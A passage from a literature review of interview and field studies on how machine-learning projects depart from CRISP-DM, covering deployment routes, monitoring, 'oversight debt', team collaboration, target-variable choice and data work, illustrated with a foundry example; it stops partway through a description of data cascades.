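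Parnas and Clements predicted that developers would discover requirements while building, and these projects fit that prediction. Plotnikova and colleagues blame CRISP-DM's "largely sequential structure", but the CRISP-DM guide rejects a fixed sequence. One of their interviewees complained more accurately that CRISP-DM is presented as dynamic but doesn't explain when teams should go back or how to do it faster.

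Some of the other gaps also look smaller when compared with the guide. Interviewees found CRISP-DM too focused on predictive models, yet Chapman and colleagues list segmentation among its problem types, accept a report as a form of deployment, and allow a subjective success criterion if the team names the person who will judge it. Practitioners may therefore perceive a gap because they never read the relevant part of the guide or have forgotten it. That is still a problem for the company, but training might fix it more cheaply than a new process model would.

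### Different routes to a live system

ING deployed models in three ways. In the first, specialists built a prototype and engineers rewrote it for live use, sometimes because the specialists worked in Python and the live system required Java. In the second, specialists exported the trained model to a system that packaged and deployed it semi-automatically without changing it. In the third, one team that included software engineers did all the work.

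Rewriting adds a hand-off, after which the live version may behave differently from the one that passed evaluation. Interviewees stressed that the live system has to prepare its data exactly as the development system did, even though live data are harder to clean. A model could also produce errors or behave differently because the live computers had different settings or less memory.

In *Developing Machine Learning Systems*, Aydin and Lichter (2023) found more variety when they interviewed nine experienced developers from three German companies and one Swiss company. They asked each developer to describe building a machine-learning system, then drew the activities as a flow chart. The experiments that led to a model always followed the activities of CRISP-DM. The projects differed in when the team built the serving infrastructure, the software that supplies a model with live data and delivers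 its predictions.

| Variant | Circumstances | Order of work |
|---|---|---|
| A | The team must first prove that the idea works; nobody has yet decided to build a product; scientists and engineers are in separate teams | Scientists experiment first, and engineers build the serving infrastructure only if the experiment succeeds |
| B | The team must prove the idea, but a product is planned; one large mixed team | The team finds a promising first model, then builds the infrastructure while improving the model |
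| C | No proof needed, though confidence is low; one large mixed team | Model and infrastructure progress in parallel from the start |
| D | No proof needed and confidence is high; one small team | The team builds and deploys the infrastructure first and spends the remaining time on the model |

In variants C and D, the team can install a placeholder model, which might return random values, so that the rest of the system can run before the real model exists. In variant D, deployment therefore comes before most of the modelling. CRISP-DM permits this order but includes no guidance on when to choose it and no task for building the infrastructure. Aydin and Lichter report that experienced project managers choose a variant largely by intuition, which doesn't help newcomers.

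The interviews cannot show which circumstance leads to which order of work. Aydin and Lichter name four factors: whether the team needs a proof of concept, whether a product is planned, how confident people are, and how the team is organised. The first three have two possible values each and the last has three, so there are 24 possible combinations, of which the table contains four. Separate teams appear only where nobody had decided on a product, so the late start on infrastructure in variant A could be due to either the separate teams or the lack of a decision. Aydin and Lichter argue more convincingly that when scientists and engineers are in separate teams, each return to experimentation means another hand-off, so frequent returns become very time-consuming.

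### After deployment

Bokrantz, Subramaniyan and Skoogh (2023), in *Realising the promises of artificial intelligence in manufacturing by enhancing CRISP-DM*, drew on six years of work with Swedish vehicle manufacturers. Between 2016 and 2020 they followed the original CRISP-DM to develop six tools for analysing bottlenecks, the machines that hold back a production line. They then reviewed what had made the tools hard to put into everyday use in factories. After that, one of them worked as a consultant on three projects at a single company and discussed the projects with the others in 18 sessions. Two of the projects were about delivery times and one was about machine failures.

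Bokrantz and colleagues added a seventh phase, operation and maintenance, in which factory staff act on the model's results and report problems with the model, while the team decides how often to check for drift and what to do about it. They distinguish two kinds of drift. In data drift, the training data no longer represent current conditions because a machine has worn down or a sensor is faulty. In concept drift, the production process has changed. At the foundry, an ageing moisture sensor would cause data drift, and a new type of casting would cause concept drift.

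In their worked example, a tool for finding bottlenecks among 13 machines, the team checks for data drift and concept drift every six months. If it finds data drift, it goes back to modelling, but if it finds concept drift, it goes back to business understanding, because the factory may now need a different tool. The interviewee at the Northern European bank wanted this sort of instruction about when to go back.

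Bokrantz and colleagues reconstructed the example by applying the extended process model to a project they had already published. The three consulting projects each had 12 weeks of formal work and together took about a year, which is a short time to observe models deteriorating. The case for the new phase therefore rests more on the researchers' judgement and earlier literature than on deterioration they observed.

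They also argue that companies neglect data engineers, who build and maintain the databases and pipelines that supply a model with data. In their account, data engineers are busiest when a project first connects its data sources and again at deployment. Factory experts are most involved at the beginning and end, and data scientists from modelling onwards. The curves illustrating this are sketches rather than records of hours worked.

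Bokrantz and colleagues claim that a project that lacks any one of these three kinds of expertise is certain to fail, but they report no comparison with projects that lacked one. The bottleneck project had six university researchers and three company engineers, which is more research help than most factories can expect.

### How the difficulties change with experience

Amershi and colleagues drew on a much larger group. They interviewed 14 people at Microsoft, nine of them managers, and then sent a questionnaire to 4,195 members of internal mailing lists on AI and machine learning. They received 551 replies, a response rate of 13.1% (the paper gives 13.6%). About four in five respondents were not managers, which helped to balance the interviews. The researchers took the nine stages of the workflow as given and asked respondents how much time they spent on each, so the survey did not test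 the workflow. Its open question about challenges left more room for unexpected answers.

The researchers used the answers and discussions with experts to identify three differences from ordinary software. First, data are harder to find, manage and track than code. Programmers have good tools for recording every version of a program, but datasets rarely come with a formal description of their columns, and those columns can change several times a day. One team dealt with this by labelling each model with its training data, and each dataset with its origin and the version of the code that extracted it.

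The second difference is that a trained model is harder to adapt for reuse than code. A programmer can copy someone else's code and edit it, whereas a model's behaviour depends on numbers set during training, which nobody can usefully edit by hand. Applying the model to a different kind of data may mean retraining or replacing it, which requires new data and skills that many software teams lack.

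The third is entanglement, which Sculley and colleagues had described at Google. Teams whose models belong to the same system have to coordinate their work even if they keep their code separate.

Amershi and colleagues also divided respondents into three groups by years of experience with AI and ranked the challenges by how often each group mentioned them. Rank 1 is the most frequent, and some challenges tied.

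| Challenge | Low experience | Medium experience | High experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obtaining, cleaning and managing data | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Education and training | 1 | 5 | 9 |
| Integrating AI into larger systems | 5 | 16 | 13 |
| AI tools | 9 | 3 | 2 |
| Scale | 10 | 4 | 3 |
| Updating, evaluating and deploying models | 15 | 6 | 4 |

Data was the top concern at every level of experience. After that, beginners worried about learning the subject and fitting a model into a product, while experienced people worried about tools, scale and keeping models up to date. The survey compared different people at one time, so it cannot show whether people solve the first set of problems and then meet the second. Amershi and colleagues suggest that experienced engineers probably also get the harder jobs.

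These rankings matter when reading the other studies, because the gaps that researchers find in a process model may depend on whom they interview. At the same company in the same year, beginners might ask for more guidance on training, while veterans might ask for a maintenance phase.

The survey also came close to testing whether a well-defined process leads to better results. For the two stages on which they spent the most time, respondents rated their team on whether it had defined goals, worked consistently, and documented, automated, measured and kept improving its work. Teams with higher average scores for a stage also tended to be rated more effective at it, with rank correlations between 0.50 and 0.76 (1 would mean the two orderings agreed perfectly). But the same person gave both ratings, so someone who was proud of the team would probably have rated it highly on both. Amershi and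 colleagues acknowledge that they had no objective measure to compare the answers with.

### What a study of one company can establish

The studies of ING, Microsoft and the Northern European bank each cover a single company. The ING study still shows that CRISP-DM's generic tasks are incomplete, because ING's independent risk review fits none of them.

A case study of one company cannot show how common a gap between a process model and practice is, or whether it comes from machine learning, the industry or the company's own habits. Both banks reported a heavy burden of compliance, but they operate in Europe under similar privacy and banking rules, so their agreement is weak evidence about a game studio or a foundry. Agreement between dissimilar organisations is more informative. Practitioners at the two banks and at Microsoft all described data as a central difficulty, and Bokrantz and colleagues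 reached a similar view in vehicle factories.

Companies can also influence what researchers hear and publish. ING's communications department approved all the results before publication, and interviewees knew that the researchers were recording them. Eight of the nine researchers on the Microsoft study worked for Microsoft. Such studies are therefore most likely to omit abandoned projects and embarrassing failures. This doesn't make their findings wrong, and the ING paper contains plenty of criticism.

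None of the studies compared projects that had closed a gap with similar projects that had not. The studies' advice to add a monitoring phase is therefore based on the sensible judgement of experienced people, without evidence of how much the phase will improve a company's results.

### Which gaps CRISP-ML(Q) fills

CRISP-ML(Q), the process model by Studer and colleagues, addresses many of the same complaints. In the table, "yes" means that CRISP-ML(Q) gives explicit guidance on the matter, whether or not anyone has shown that the guidance works.

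| Type of gap | What the studies found missing or weak | Nearest equivalent in CRISP-DM | Does CRISP-ML(Q) repair it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing phase | Monitoring and maintenance (ING, vehicle manufacturers) | A plan, written during deployment | Yes, as a separate phase |
| Missing phase | Feasibility study with a decision to continue or stop (ING) | Analysis of costs, benefits and risks | Yes, as a task in the first phase |
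| Missing phase | Building the serving infrastructure (German and Swiss developers) | A deployment plan | Partly: it covers hardware and gradual release, but not when to build the surrounding software |
| Missing link | From data back to the business aim (Northern European bank) | Permission to go back, without instructions | Yes, by merging the two phases |
| Missing link | From the needs of the live system to the choice of model (Northern European bank) | A general list of requirements and constraints | Yes: the team sets these requirements in the first phase and uses them to select models |
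| Missing role | Data engineer (vehicle manufacturers) | "Technical support" in a list of personnel | No |
| Missing role | Named responsibilities for business departments (Northern European bank) | Business experts in the same list | Partly: domain experts help to set the scope and approve deployment |
| Missing control | Trial in a real business setting (Northern European bank) | A check against business aims, with no trial specified | Yes, through tests under live conditions and with users |
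| Missing control | Peer-reviewed documentation (ING) | Written reports from most tasks | Partly: it requires records of experiments and a review of the first phase's documents |
| Missing control | Privacy and regulatory checks (both banks) | A reminder to list legal issues and confirm permission to use the data | No |
| Missing control | Independent model risk assessment (ING) | None | No |

CRISP-ML(Q) helps most with problems the project team can solve itself, for example by testing a model on live data or by agreeing early on how fast it must respond. It helps less when the team needs another department to provide staff or give approval. Its risk checks cannot replace ING's model risk assessment, because the project team carries them out. Studer and colleagues call legal constraints essential for any business application but leave them outside the scope of their paper, so a bank that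 adopted CRISP-ML(Q) would still have to write its own rules for who reviews a model and who can reject it.

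## Interviews about moving models from prototype to production

An analyst at the foundry who works in a notebook sees the result of every cell and can stop when something looks wrong. A deployed model has to assess castings overnight on data that nobody has looked at. Four interview studies describe how practitioners move from the notebook to the deployed model. Besides rewriting the code, they have to build checks, release the model gradually and reach agreements with other teams, none of which the prototype required.

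### The work of machine-learning engineers

For *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production*, Shankar, Garcia and colleagues (2024) interviewed 18 machine-learning engineers, the people who deploy models and keep them working. They worked at companies of all sizes, on products such as autonomous vehicles, chatbots and advertising. The researchers had expected automation to take over most of the work after deployment. Pipelines ran on a schedule, but engineers still chose what to change, approved each release and dealt with failures.

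The researchers identified four recurring activities. In data preparation, pipelines fetch and clean new data and often retrain the model in the same run, while engineers maintain label quality. In experimentation, engineers try to improve the pipeline, more often by adding a feature than by changing the type of model. Evaluation and deployment form a single activity, because engineers keep testing a change as they release it to more people. In monitoring and response, engineers watch the live system and repair it.

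None of the four corresponds to CRISP-DM's business understanding phase. The engineers agreed on business measures with product managers, but as part of evaluation. CRISP-DM describes a project from its start, but many of the engineers had inherited models that were already running, and one said that some models at the company were six or seven years old.

No interviewee reported a scientific procedure for deciding how often to run a pipeline. One team retrained its model every three to four hours because that was how long training took. Another retrained daily because a single nightly job was simpler than two schedules. Frequent retraining also depends on labels arriving in time. An engineer in finance said that feedback always came at least two weeks late, so the team might not learn of a failure until two weeks after it began.

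### Releasing a model in stages

In CRISP-DM, evaluation comes before deployment. Ten of the 18 engineers described combining the two by releasing a new model to a growing share of users, usually in one to four stages. A company might start with a test system, then release the model to a small group of customers, and finally to all of them. At each stage an engineer reviews the results and decides whether to continue.

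Small early stages can catch a broken model but include too few users to measure a modest improvement. Suppose 5% of a website's visitors subscribe, and a team uses the old model for 1,000 visitors and the new one for another 1,000. The two subscription rates would typically differ by about one percentage point by chance alone, so the team couldn't detect a rise from 5% to 5.5%. With 50,000 visitors in each group, the typical chance difference falls to about 0.14 points, and the team could detect the same rise.

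A full release can therefore take several months. By then, users' behaviour may have changed so much that the original idea no longer makes sense. The company may also have switched to a different measure of success, which can end the release halfway.

Ten engineers also said their teams kept changing their evaluation data instead of relying on one fixed test set. At one small company, every failed prediction went into a queue that three people reviewed once a week, and analysts then collected similar examples for the evaluation data. An engineer at a bank grouped the model's errors and made a separate evaluation set for each group where it did badly, because a good overall score can hide poor results for some customers.

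Changing the test data makes scores from different months hard to compare. A model that classifies 950 of 1,000 castings correctly scores 95%. If the foundry adds 100 difficult castings and the model gets 40 of them right, its score falls to 990/1,100, or 90%, even though the model hasn't changed. Before replacing the model, the team has to test it and the new one on the same castings. The advice in CRISP-ML(Q) to keep one test set unused until the final evaluation is harder to follow when a team keeps updating its model, because no evaluation is final.

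### On call for a model

Six engineers described on-call rotas, in which one person is responsible for a live model for a week or two. That person opens a ticket for each problem and writes a report at the end of the shift. Some teams also set a minimum standard, such as 95% accuracy, and treat a pipeline that falls below it as broken.

Most alerts turn out to be unimportant. One engineer estimated that about 90% needed no immediate action, and could remember only one in years that had justified getting up at night. People who receive too many false alarms may silence them and miss a real failure, a problem called alert fatigue. At another company, new engineers found their first two shifts so bewildering that new hires now start by shadowing a colleague.

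A low false-alarm rate doesn't prevent this when there are many checks. Suppose the foundry checks 200 features every night, and each check raises a false alarm on 1% of nights. The engineer on call can expect two false alarms a night, or 28 in a two-week shift. If one real fault also triggers an alert in that time, only 1 alert in 29 is genuine. Looser limits would reduce the false alarms but also let more small faults through. One engineer said teams have the software to send alerts, but nobody knows where to set the limits.

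Other faults set off no alert. An engineer working on autonomous vehicles described a change to the training code that had swapped two variables. Training accuracy was still high, and the team found the mistake only because a colleague happened to read the code closely.

### Velocity, visibility and versioning

Shankar and colleagues conclude that successful teams pursue velocity, visibility and versioning. Velocity means getting quickly from an idea to a tested model, for example within a day. Visibility means that everyone affected by a pipeline can see what it is doing and how well. Versioning means tracking every version of the data, code, models and hand-written rules, so that a team can see what changed or return to an earlier version.

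Velocity can conflict with versioning. Suppose an engineer at the foundry wants to try three date ranges for the training data, three sets of features, three algorithms and three settings for each algorithm. That makes 81 combinations, which could all finish overnight with enough computers. Software can record every one, but the engineer still has to work out why the best version performed better and whether the result was luck. One interviewee stopped running many experiments in parallel and became more productive by working on one idea for a week at a time. The popular claim that 90% of models never reach production is misguided, according to Shankar and colleagues, because experiments produce so many versions that nobody intends to release.

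Quick repairs cause a similar problem. One company's model kept failing to recognise the name of the Egyptian president, which has many spellings. Retraining would have meant relabelling the training data, so an engineer added a rule that caught similar spellings. The rule worked quickly, but it was one more thing to maintain alongside the model. Another engineer said that removing such rules was too risky, even after the model had improved, because other parts of the system might depend on them.

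The evidence that these aims lead to success is weak. All 18 engineers were responsible for models in production, so the researchers had no failed projects for comparison. Teams whose models failed may have valued velocity just as highly.

### Oversight debt

Engineers at ING sometimes rewrote a prototype for live use. *It Comes in Notebooks* (Shome, Cruz and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of conversion in detail. It draws on interviews with 13 practitioners in Europe, all of whom had started their prototypes in notebooks and later moved the code into scripts. The paper identifies 23 engineering changes in five groups, and seven trade-offs in which improving one quality makes another worse.

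| Group | Number of changes | Examples | Trade-offs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code restructuring | 6 | Deleting plots and abandoned experiments; dividing the code into functions | Tidy code slows down exploration and is wasted if the team drops the prototype |
| Data pipeline development | 3 | Moving from a sample file to the full data; saving intermediate results | Working on a laptop is faster, but the live system may run different software versions |
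| Testing and validation | 5 | Checking data automatically; testing the model on simulated drift | Tests make the system more reliable, but they take time to build and may need rework when the technology changes |
| Pipeline automation | 5 | Replacing notebooks with scripts; recording exact software versions | Older systems that the business depends on can be changed only slowly; scripts are easier to maintain but harder to debug, so some people keep both |
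| Monitoring and observability | 4 | Logging; sending alerts; recording which inputs led to each prediction | Privacy rules may forbid storing the data needed for monitoring; less communication between teams saves time but can hide failures |

Shome and colleagues argue that many of these changes address what they call oversight debt. Someone who works in a notebook checks the data and results by looking at them after running each cell. These checks aren't written into the code, so they disappear when it runs unattended, and the team has to build software to replace them even if the notebook is well written.

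One such check at the foundry might be a plot of sand temperatures. The analyst sees most readings clustered around 35 degrees and a spike at zero, realises that a sensor has failed and removes the zeros. Turning this glance into software takes several steps:

1. The analyst states the expectation as a rule, such as "every reading is between 15 and 60 degrees, and no more than 1% are missing". The pipeline tests the rule whenever new data arrive.
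2. The team decides what happens if the test fails. The pipeline might flag the problem and carry on, or it might stop before bad data reach the model. One of the interviewees deliberately made the pipeline stop, so that nobody would base a decision on faulty figures.
3. The pipeline saves the readings and records which test failed, because there is no longer a plot on the screen for anyone to examine.
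4. The pipeline alerts a named person who knows what to do.

The automated check runs every night, but it detects only the problems that somebody anticipated. Suppose the foundry starts buying sand from two suppliers, and half the readings are now near 25 degrees and half near 45. Every reading passes the test, and the average is still 35. A person looking at the plot would immediately notice two humps. A test that compares the whole distribution with last month's could detect the change, but only if the team had thought to add it. Shome and colleagues' interviewees still reviewed predictions by eye, usually against those of the previous few weeks, because they did not trust alerts to catch a gradual decline.

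Oversight debt is a useful idea for planning, because a manager who budgets only for tidying up code will underestimate the work. But Shome and colleagues go too far when they say that teams can replace human checks only when they move to production. An analyst could write the temperature rule in the notebook on the day the spike appears, though the effort might be wasted if the team later abandoned the prototype. They also suggest that replacing human checks often takes more effort than restructuring code, but they did not measure the hours spent on either.

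They leave open whether coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs with little supervision, will reduce this debt or leave developers with a poorer understanding of their own systems. An agent can easily write the temperature test, but choosing its limits is harder because they depend on facts about the foundry that perhaps nobody has written down.

### Who sets the requirements

When several teams share the work, the checks also depend on what each team knows. For *Collaboration Challenges in Building ML-Enabled Systems* (2021), Nahar, Lewis and colleagues interviewed 45 practitioners from 28 organisations about how data scientists and software engineers work together. They distinguish the model team, which trains the model, from the product team, which builds the software around it. In some organisations, the same people did both.

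In 13 of the 28 organisations, the model came first and a product was designed around it later. In another 13, the product came first and the model had to fit it. The remaining two developed both in parallel. CRISP-DM starts with the organisation's aim, so it fits the product-first projects best. In the model-first projects, the finished model's capabilities influenced what the product was supposed to do.

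Each order caused its own difficulties. Data scientists who worked without a product team tended to neglect things such as ease of use. When product teams worked without data scientists, they promised results that no model could deliver, and one project manager wanted to claim that a model would produce no false positives (false alarms). Model teams rarely received any requirements beyond accuracy and data security. The two organisations that worked in parallel reported fewer problems, because data scientists could reject unrealistic requirements early. However, two cases are too few to establish that this order is better.

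One organisation closely resembles the foundry. A small product team there develops and uses a quality-control system for a production process, and four data scientists at another company supply the model. The product team sets the requirements, provides the confidential training data and has more power in negotiations. One data scientist said the product team had decided which data made sense and the data scientists "had no say on that". Another spent a lot of time persuading the product team that data quality mattered.

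### What happens when there are fewer hand-offs

A company can avoid some hand-offs by giving the whole job to one person. For *Exploring Collaboration and Communication Challenges in ML Engineering Teams*, Azamnouri, Haug and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 practitioners at a global semiconductor company. The company has no central machine-learning team, and staff from different departments join projects as their skills are needed. Data scientists there often do the whole job, from extracting data to deployment, because there are few specialist engineers.

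The researchers identified 16 challenges, and unclear roles and duties came up most often. One data scientist had been given enough projects for several people, so they built many quick proofs of concept instead of developing a few ideas thoroughly. Another data scientist said that keeping the same people on a project from start to finish preserved knowledge. But someone who builds an entire pipeline still depends on other departments for data, computers and expert advice.

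A process engineer described an integration task that people had estimated would take 100 hours. It took about two after the departments talked directly about what they needed and could deliver. The story shows that the departments had been planning around very different ideas of the task, but it doesn't prove that the conversation saved 98 hours, because the original estimate may have been wrong.

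Production experts also influence whether anyone accepts the model. One data scientist's model marked more defects than human inspectors, and some colleagues concluded that it was worse. If the inspectors' verdicts serve as the labels, every defect that only the model finds counts as a false alarm. Somebody who understands the product has to examine the disputed parts to tell whether the model is making mistakes or finding defects the inspectors missed.

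### Who sees the live data and notices a failure

The team that trains a model does not always run it. In four of the organisations that Nahar and colleagues studied, the model team handed over code or a model file, and the product team deployed it. In 18, the model team deployed the model, usually behind an API (an interface that lets one program send requests to another). In five, one team or person did everything. The last organisation had a separate deployment team.

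Product teams that supplied the training data often delivered it once and thought that was enough. A data scientist in another organisation received a spreadsheet with only 50 rows. Without access to live data, the model team can't tell whether the training data resembles the data the model will receive in production. Several interviewees had built models that did well in development and then failed in production for this reason.

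Only 11 of the 28 organisations collected telemetry, the automatic records of how a live system behaves. The product or operations team owned these records, and the model team couldn't always see them. Four practitioners relied on the product team to tell them about problems. Others said product and operations staff did not know enough about data science to give useful feedback.

This division of knowledge matters most for silent failures, in which a system keeps running and its answers look valid but get worse. Suppose an outside company runs the foundry's model behind an API, and a technician recalibrates the moisture sensor. The outside company may see the moisture readings fall without knowing why. The foundry knows about the recalibration and will eventually learn which castings were defective, but it may never look at the model's inputs. Each team has information that the other needs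 to diagnose the problem.

One practitioner interviewed by Shome and colleagues described a near miss. The developers had withheld some of their decisions from the operations team to save time on coordination. Somebody then changed a database query in the pipeline. Nothing crashed, but the data were wrong, and the practitioner said the mistake could have cost "close to millions of euros". The company later introduced automatic alerts. These may catch the next such error, but the operations team can't learn from them why the developers changed something.

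Monitoring tools offer only partial help. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 academic and industry sources and found that software now does much of the work of detecting problems, while people still set up the monitors, investigate the causes and decide what to do. None of the sources covered an entire system, from incoming data to the effect on the business. Of the 78 that presented a tool or method, 45 did not formally evaluate it, 24 tested it offline or under controlled conditions, and only nine tested it in live production.

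### Who takes part in interview studies

The engineers in Shankar and colleagues' study watched their models closely, while most organisations in Nahar and colleagues' study collected no telemetry. Recruitment probably explains much of the difference. Shankar and colleagues looked for people whose jobs included monitoring models in production. Nahar and colleagues deliberately recruited mostly outside the largest technology companies, where they found monitoring was best established.

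A broader survey suggests that both pictures are realistic. *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Grundy and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 91 practitioners in 11 countries and found that 70% had encountered problems with live systems. Many still monitored by hand because automated tools were too complicated or did not suit their systems. Respondents also complained of alert fatigue and difficulty setting alert thresholds. The paper cites an earlier survey of 188 practitioners, by Zimelewicz and colleagues, which found that most models in production were not monitored at all.

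All four interview studies found at least some participants through personal contacts, professional networks or recommendations from other interviewees. Shome and colleagues' participants had a median of only four years' experience, and about a third worked in academia. At the semiconductor company, a representative introduced the study at the start of each interview and then left the call. Interviewees there could also delete passages from their transcripts.

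Most of the numbers interviewees gave are their own estimates. A company could count unimportant alerts in its alert log and use its pipeline logs to calculate what share of retrained models it deploys.

Failed projects are largely missing from these interviews. Shome and colleagues accepted only people who had worked on at least one system that reached users, and Nahar and colleagues chose projects that were in production or heading there. Interviewees did mention abandoned prototypes and cancelled releases, but the researchers did not follow those projects to find out why they had ended.

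## Field observation and interviews about choosing problems and making data

The interview studies of production work mostly missed projects that ended early. Passi and Barocas describe one such project in *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (2019). For this ethnography, Passi worked for six months in 2017 as a data scientist at a large American e-commerce and media company while studying it. The team trained several models, but the company halted the project before using any of them. Much of the trouble came from choosing a problem and finding data for it, which are the first steps in CRISP-DM.

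### From better leads to a credit score above 500

One of the company's businesses sold leads to car dealers. Each lead was a record of somebody who wanted a car loan but had a poor credit score or little credit history. The project manager wanted to use data science to improve the quality of the leads so that dealers would keep buying them.

Colleagues disagreed about what made a lead good. Some looked at the applicant's salary, and others asked whether the dealer had the right car in stock. They all agreed that a good lead brought the dealer business, and they narrowed this to whether the dealer would approve a loan. Because dealers had different approval rules, the task became matching each applicant with the dealer most likely to approve the loan. The target variable, the quantity a model learns to predict, was the dealer's decision.

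The business had handled nearly two million leads in 2017 alone, but few dealers told it whom they had approved, and they had little reason to. The data scientists said they could not train a matching model on so few decisions and advised the business to collect more. Meanwhile, both teams looked for something they could predict with the existing data.

They settled on credit scores, which strongly influence dealers' decisions. US law prevented the business from obtaining exact scores without the applicants' consent, but partner companies had supplied approximate ranges for about 100,000 leads, roughly a tenth of the total. These ranges improved the business's predictions of who would get a loan, so the teams asked whether a model could estimate scores for the rest.

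The partners had divided the scores into different ranges. One might use 476–525 and another 451–500. While a data scientist was trying to reconcile them, the business analysts said the model needed to separate only two groups, applicants with scores above 500 and everyone else. Market analysis and word of mouth suggested that the first group was much more likely to be approved. But many leads were in the 476–525 range and could belong to either group, and the models did little better than chance.

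More data might have helped. The team tried free tax statistics for each postal area, which made no difference. The credit bureau Experian sold more detailed data, but the data scientist couldn't tell whether it would help unless the team bought it, and they decided not to buy it. Two months later, the company halted the project.

The teams had replaced quality with the chance of getting a loan, then with a dealer's decision, and finally with a score above 500. Each step was reasonable given the one before, but nobody had set out to find people with scores above 500. *Measurement as Bricolage*, a 2025 study of how data scientists construct target variables, classifies this kind of change as "swapping", one of five strategies for reformulating a prediction problem.

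Like Trabelsi and colleagues, Passi and Barocas find that CRISP-DM offers little help with turning a business aim into a data-mining problem. They also object that it treats this work mainly as part of the first phase. The CRISP-DM guide allows teams to go back, as the data miners at the Northern European bank often did. But the car-loan team changed its target because it lacked data on the original one, not because it had learned more about what dealers wanted.

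### What a different target does to people

Suppose an applicant has a credit score of 480, and one dealer often approves people with similar scores. A model trained on dealers' decisions could send the lead to this dealer, but a model that selects for scores above 500 would reject it, and the applicant might never hear from anyone.

The matching model isn't necessarily fairer. If dealers had been unfairly turning some people away, a model trained on their decisions would learn to do the same, whereas the threshold might introduce dealers to applicants they would normally overlook. Passi and Barocas found that staff did not explicitly debate such consequences. Business requirements and the available data influenced the choice of target far more than anyone's ethical views did.

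A bad choice of target may also not show up in the model's test results. Passi and Barocas give the example of using arrests as a proxy for crime, although arrests are a racially biased record of who commits it. The training data and the test data share this bias. If 10% of the labels in both were wrong, a model that always predicted the truth would score 90%, while one that matched every label, including the wrong ones, would score 100%.

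### How teams come to accept a model

Passi and Jackson (2018), in *Trust in Data Science*, evidently draw on the same fieldwork to describe how staff decided whether to believe a model. In one project, data scientists were predicting which customers of a subscription business would cancel. About 30% of the customers flagged by their better model did cancel, compared with about 20% for the other model. The data scientists called this measure "accuracy", though it is usually called precision. One business analyst had expected 80 or 90%.

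The scores did not improve, but the data science team gradually became less disappointed. Its members argued that customers leave for reasons that no dataset records, so some correct predictions were better than none. They also replaced the yes-or-no labels with a list of customers ranked by their probability of cancelling, which drew attention to the customers at highest risk instead of to the number of mistakes.

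Precision was a poor guide to what the business needed. The technology chief gave the example of contacting 2,700 customers a month, and said that a list of that length would be "gold" if it included all 500 who were likely to cancel. The precision of such a list would be only about 19% (500/2,700), lower than that of either model. A list of 100 customers, 30 of whom were about to leave, would have a precision of 30% but miss the other 470. He wanted high recall first and fewer wasted calls later, whereas the data scientists had concentrated on not flagging loyal customers.

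When the team presented its results, the business analysts called them useful within minutes. Nobody checked individual customer accounts, and performance scores came up only once in an hour. The analysts relied on a list of the features that mattered most to the models, and they already considered several of those features important. When one analyst asked why a feature he expected was not near the top, the project manager suggested it might have become less important because the business was already acting on it.

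That may have been true. But if familiar features confirm that a model works and surprising ones count as discoveries, no list of features can be evidence against the model. The analysts also agreed to a pilot to see whether the predictions helped reduce cancellations, which was a much better test.

Passi and Jackson also describe a car-loan project. It appears to be the same one that Passi and Barocas describe, because several quotations and their dates match, though the names differ. In Passi and Jackson's account, the data scientist deleted all the leads with scores in the 476–525 range, and the model's precision rose to 76%. Passi and Barocas don't mention this episode.

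The higher figure would not have carried over to live use. Most new applicants arrive without a score, so nobody can tell which of them to exclude. Suppose the model labels 1,000 new applicants as above 500, and 300 of them are actually in the difficult range. If the model is correct for 76% of the other 700 and for half of the 300, it is correct for 532 + 150 = 682 applicants, or 68%. Even 76% might not be impressive. If 70% of the applicants left after the exclusion had scores above 500, picking from them at random would achieve 70%.

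The business team disliked the score and did not trust the model enough even for a pilot. The data scientist had explained how this type of model works in general, but the team wanted to know why it made particular decisions. This team refused to test a model with a precision of 76%, while another business at the same company agreed to test one with 30% after receiving an explanation that matched what its analysts already believed. The projects differed in other ways too, so the explanation may not be the whole reason, but the scores alone did not decide the outcome.

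### Work that does not count as work

Meetings, explanations and arguments about definitions took up much of these projects, but practitioners may leave them out when they describe their jobs. In *The construction of work in artificial intelligence* (1993), the anthropologist Diana Forsythe reported such omissions among people who built expert systems, programs that apply knowledge taken from a human specialist. According to the account of Forsythe's research in Widder's *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor* (2024), these builders used the word "work" for building systems, and didn't count grant writing, meetings or even the interviews in which they learned what the specialist knew.

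Forsythe argued that the builders were just as selective when they studied the specialists. They recorded only part of what the specialists knew and did, and the resulting programs failed in real situations that the recorded knowledge didn't cover. The builders saw these failures as a purely technical problem. Her explanation is plausible, but observation alone can't show whether hers or theirs is right. Testing this would require comparing programs based on narrow and fuller accounts of the same specialist's work.

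Practitioners still rank tasks in a similar way. Widder interviewed 75 technologists between 2021 and 2023 and often asked which work they considered a chore. They most often named the paperwork needed to release a system, including ethics questionnaires. One machine-learning engineer, the only woman on her team, had worked out how to do this paperwork for one product, and after that her colleagues always left it to her.

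### Five ways of working with data

A process model that begins with collecting data can suggest that the data already exist. In *How Data Science Workers Work with Data*, Muller, Lange and colleagues (2019) distinguish the discovery, capture, curation, design and creation of data. The examples below apply these terms to the foundry.

| Activity | Example at the foundry |
|---|---|
| Discovery | Finding out that the maintenance department has a log of every sensor it has replaced |
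| Capture | Storing each day's moisture readings instead of overwriting them |
| Curation | Deciding whether a temperature of zero means a failed sensor |
| Design | Turning the readings into a feature, such as the change in moisture over the past hour |
| Creation | Asking inspectors to label photographs of castings as sound or defective |

Missing any of these activities can limit the model. At the subscription business, the more precise of the two models used records of customers' actions, but the company overwrote those records every day. The other model had two years of monthly data.

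Curation can also depend on knowledge the analyst lacks. The data scientist on the car-loan project noticed that more than 50,000 applicants earned over $5,000 a month. He assumed people with such incomes would not need this kind of loan and planned to fix the data. Two senior colleagues stopped him, because someone with a good salary may still have debts or have been through bankruptcy. In the CRISP-DM guide, this would all come under "clean data". Working alone, he might have removed thousands of genuine customers and recorded it as routine cleaning.

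### How a data cascade develops

For *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (2021), Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues interviewed 53 practitioners: 23 in India, 16 in the United States and 14 in East and West Africa. The practitioners worked in fields such as health, farming and conservation, where a model's mistakes can seriously harm people or animals. About three-quarters had to collect data from scratch.

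The researchers define data cascades as "compounding events causing negative, downstream effects from data issues", which lead to technical debt over time. A wildlife project in India shows how one develops:

1. The team had records of past poaching, but most attacks were missing from them. The team did not know this.
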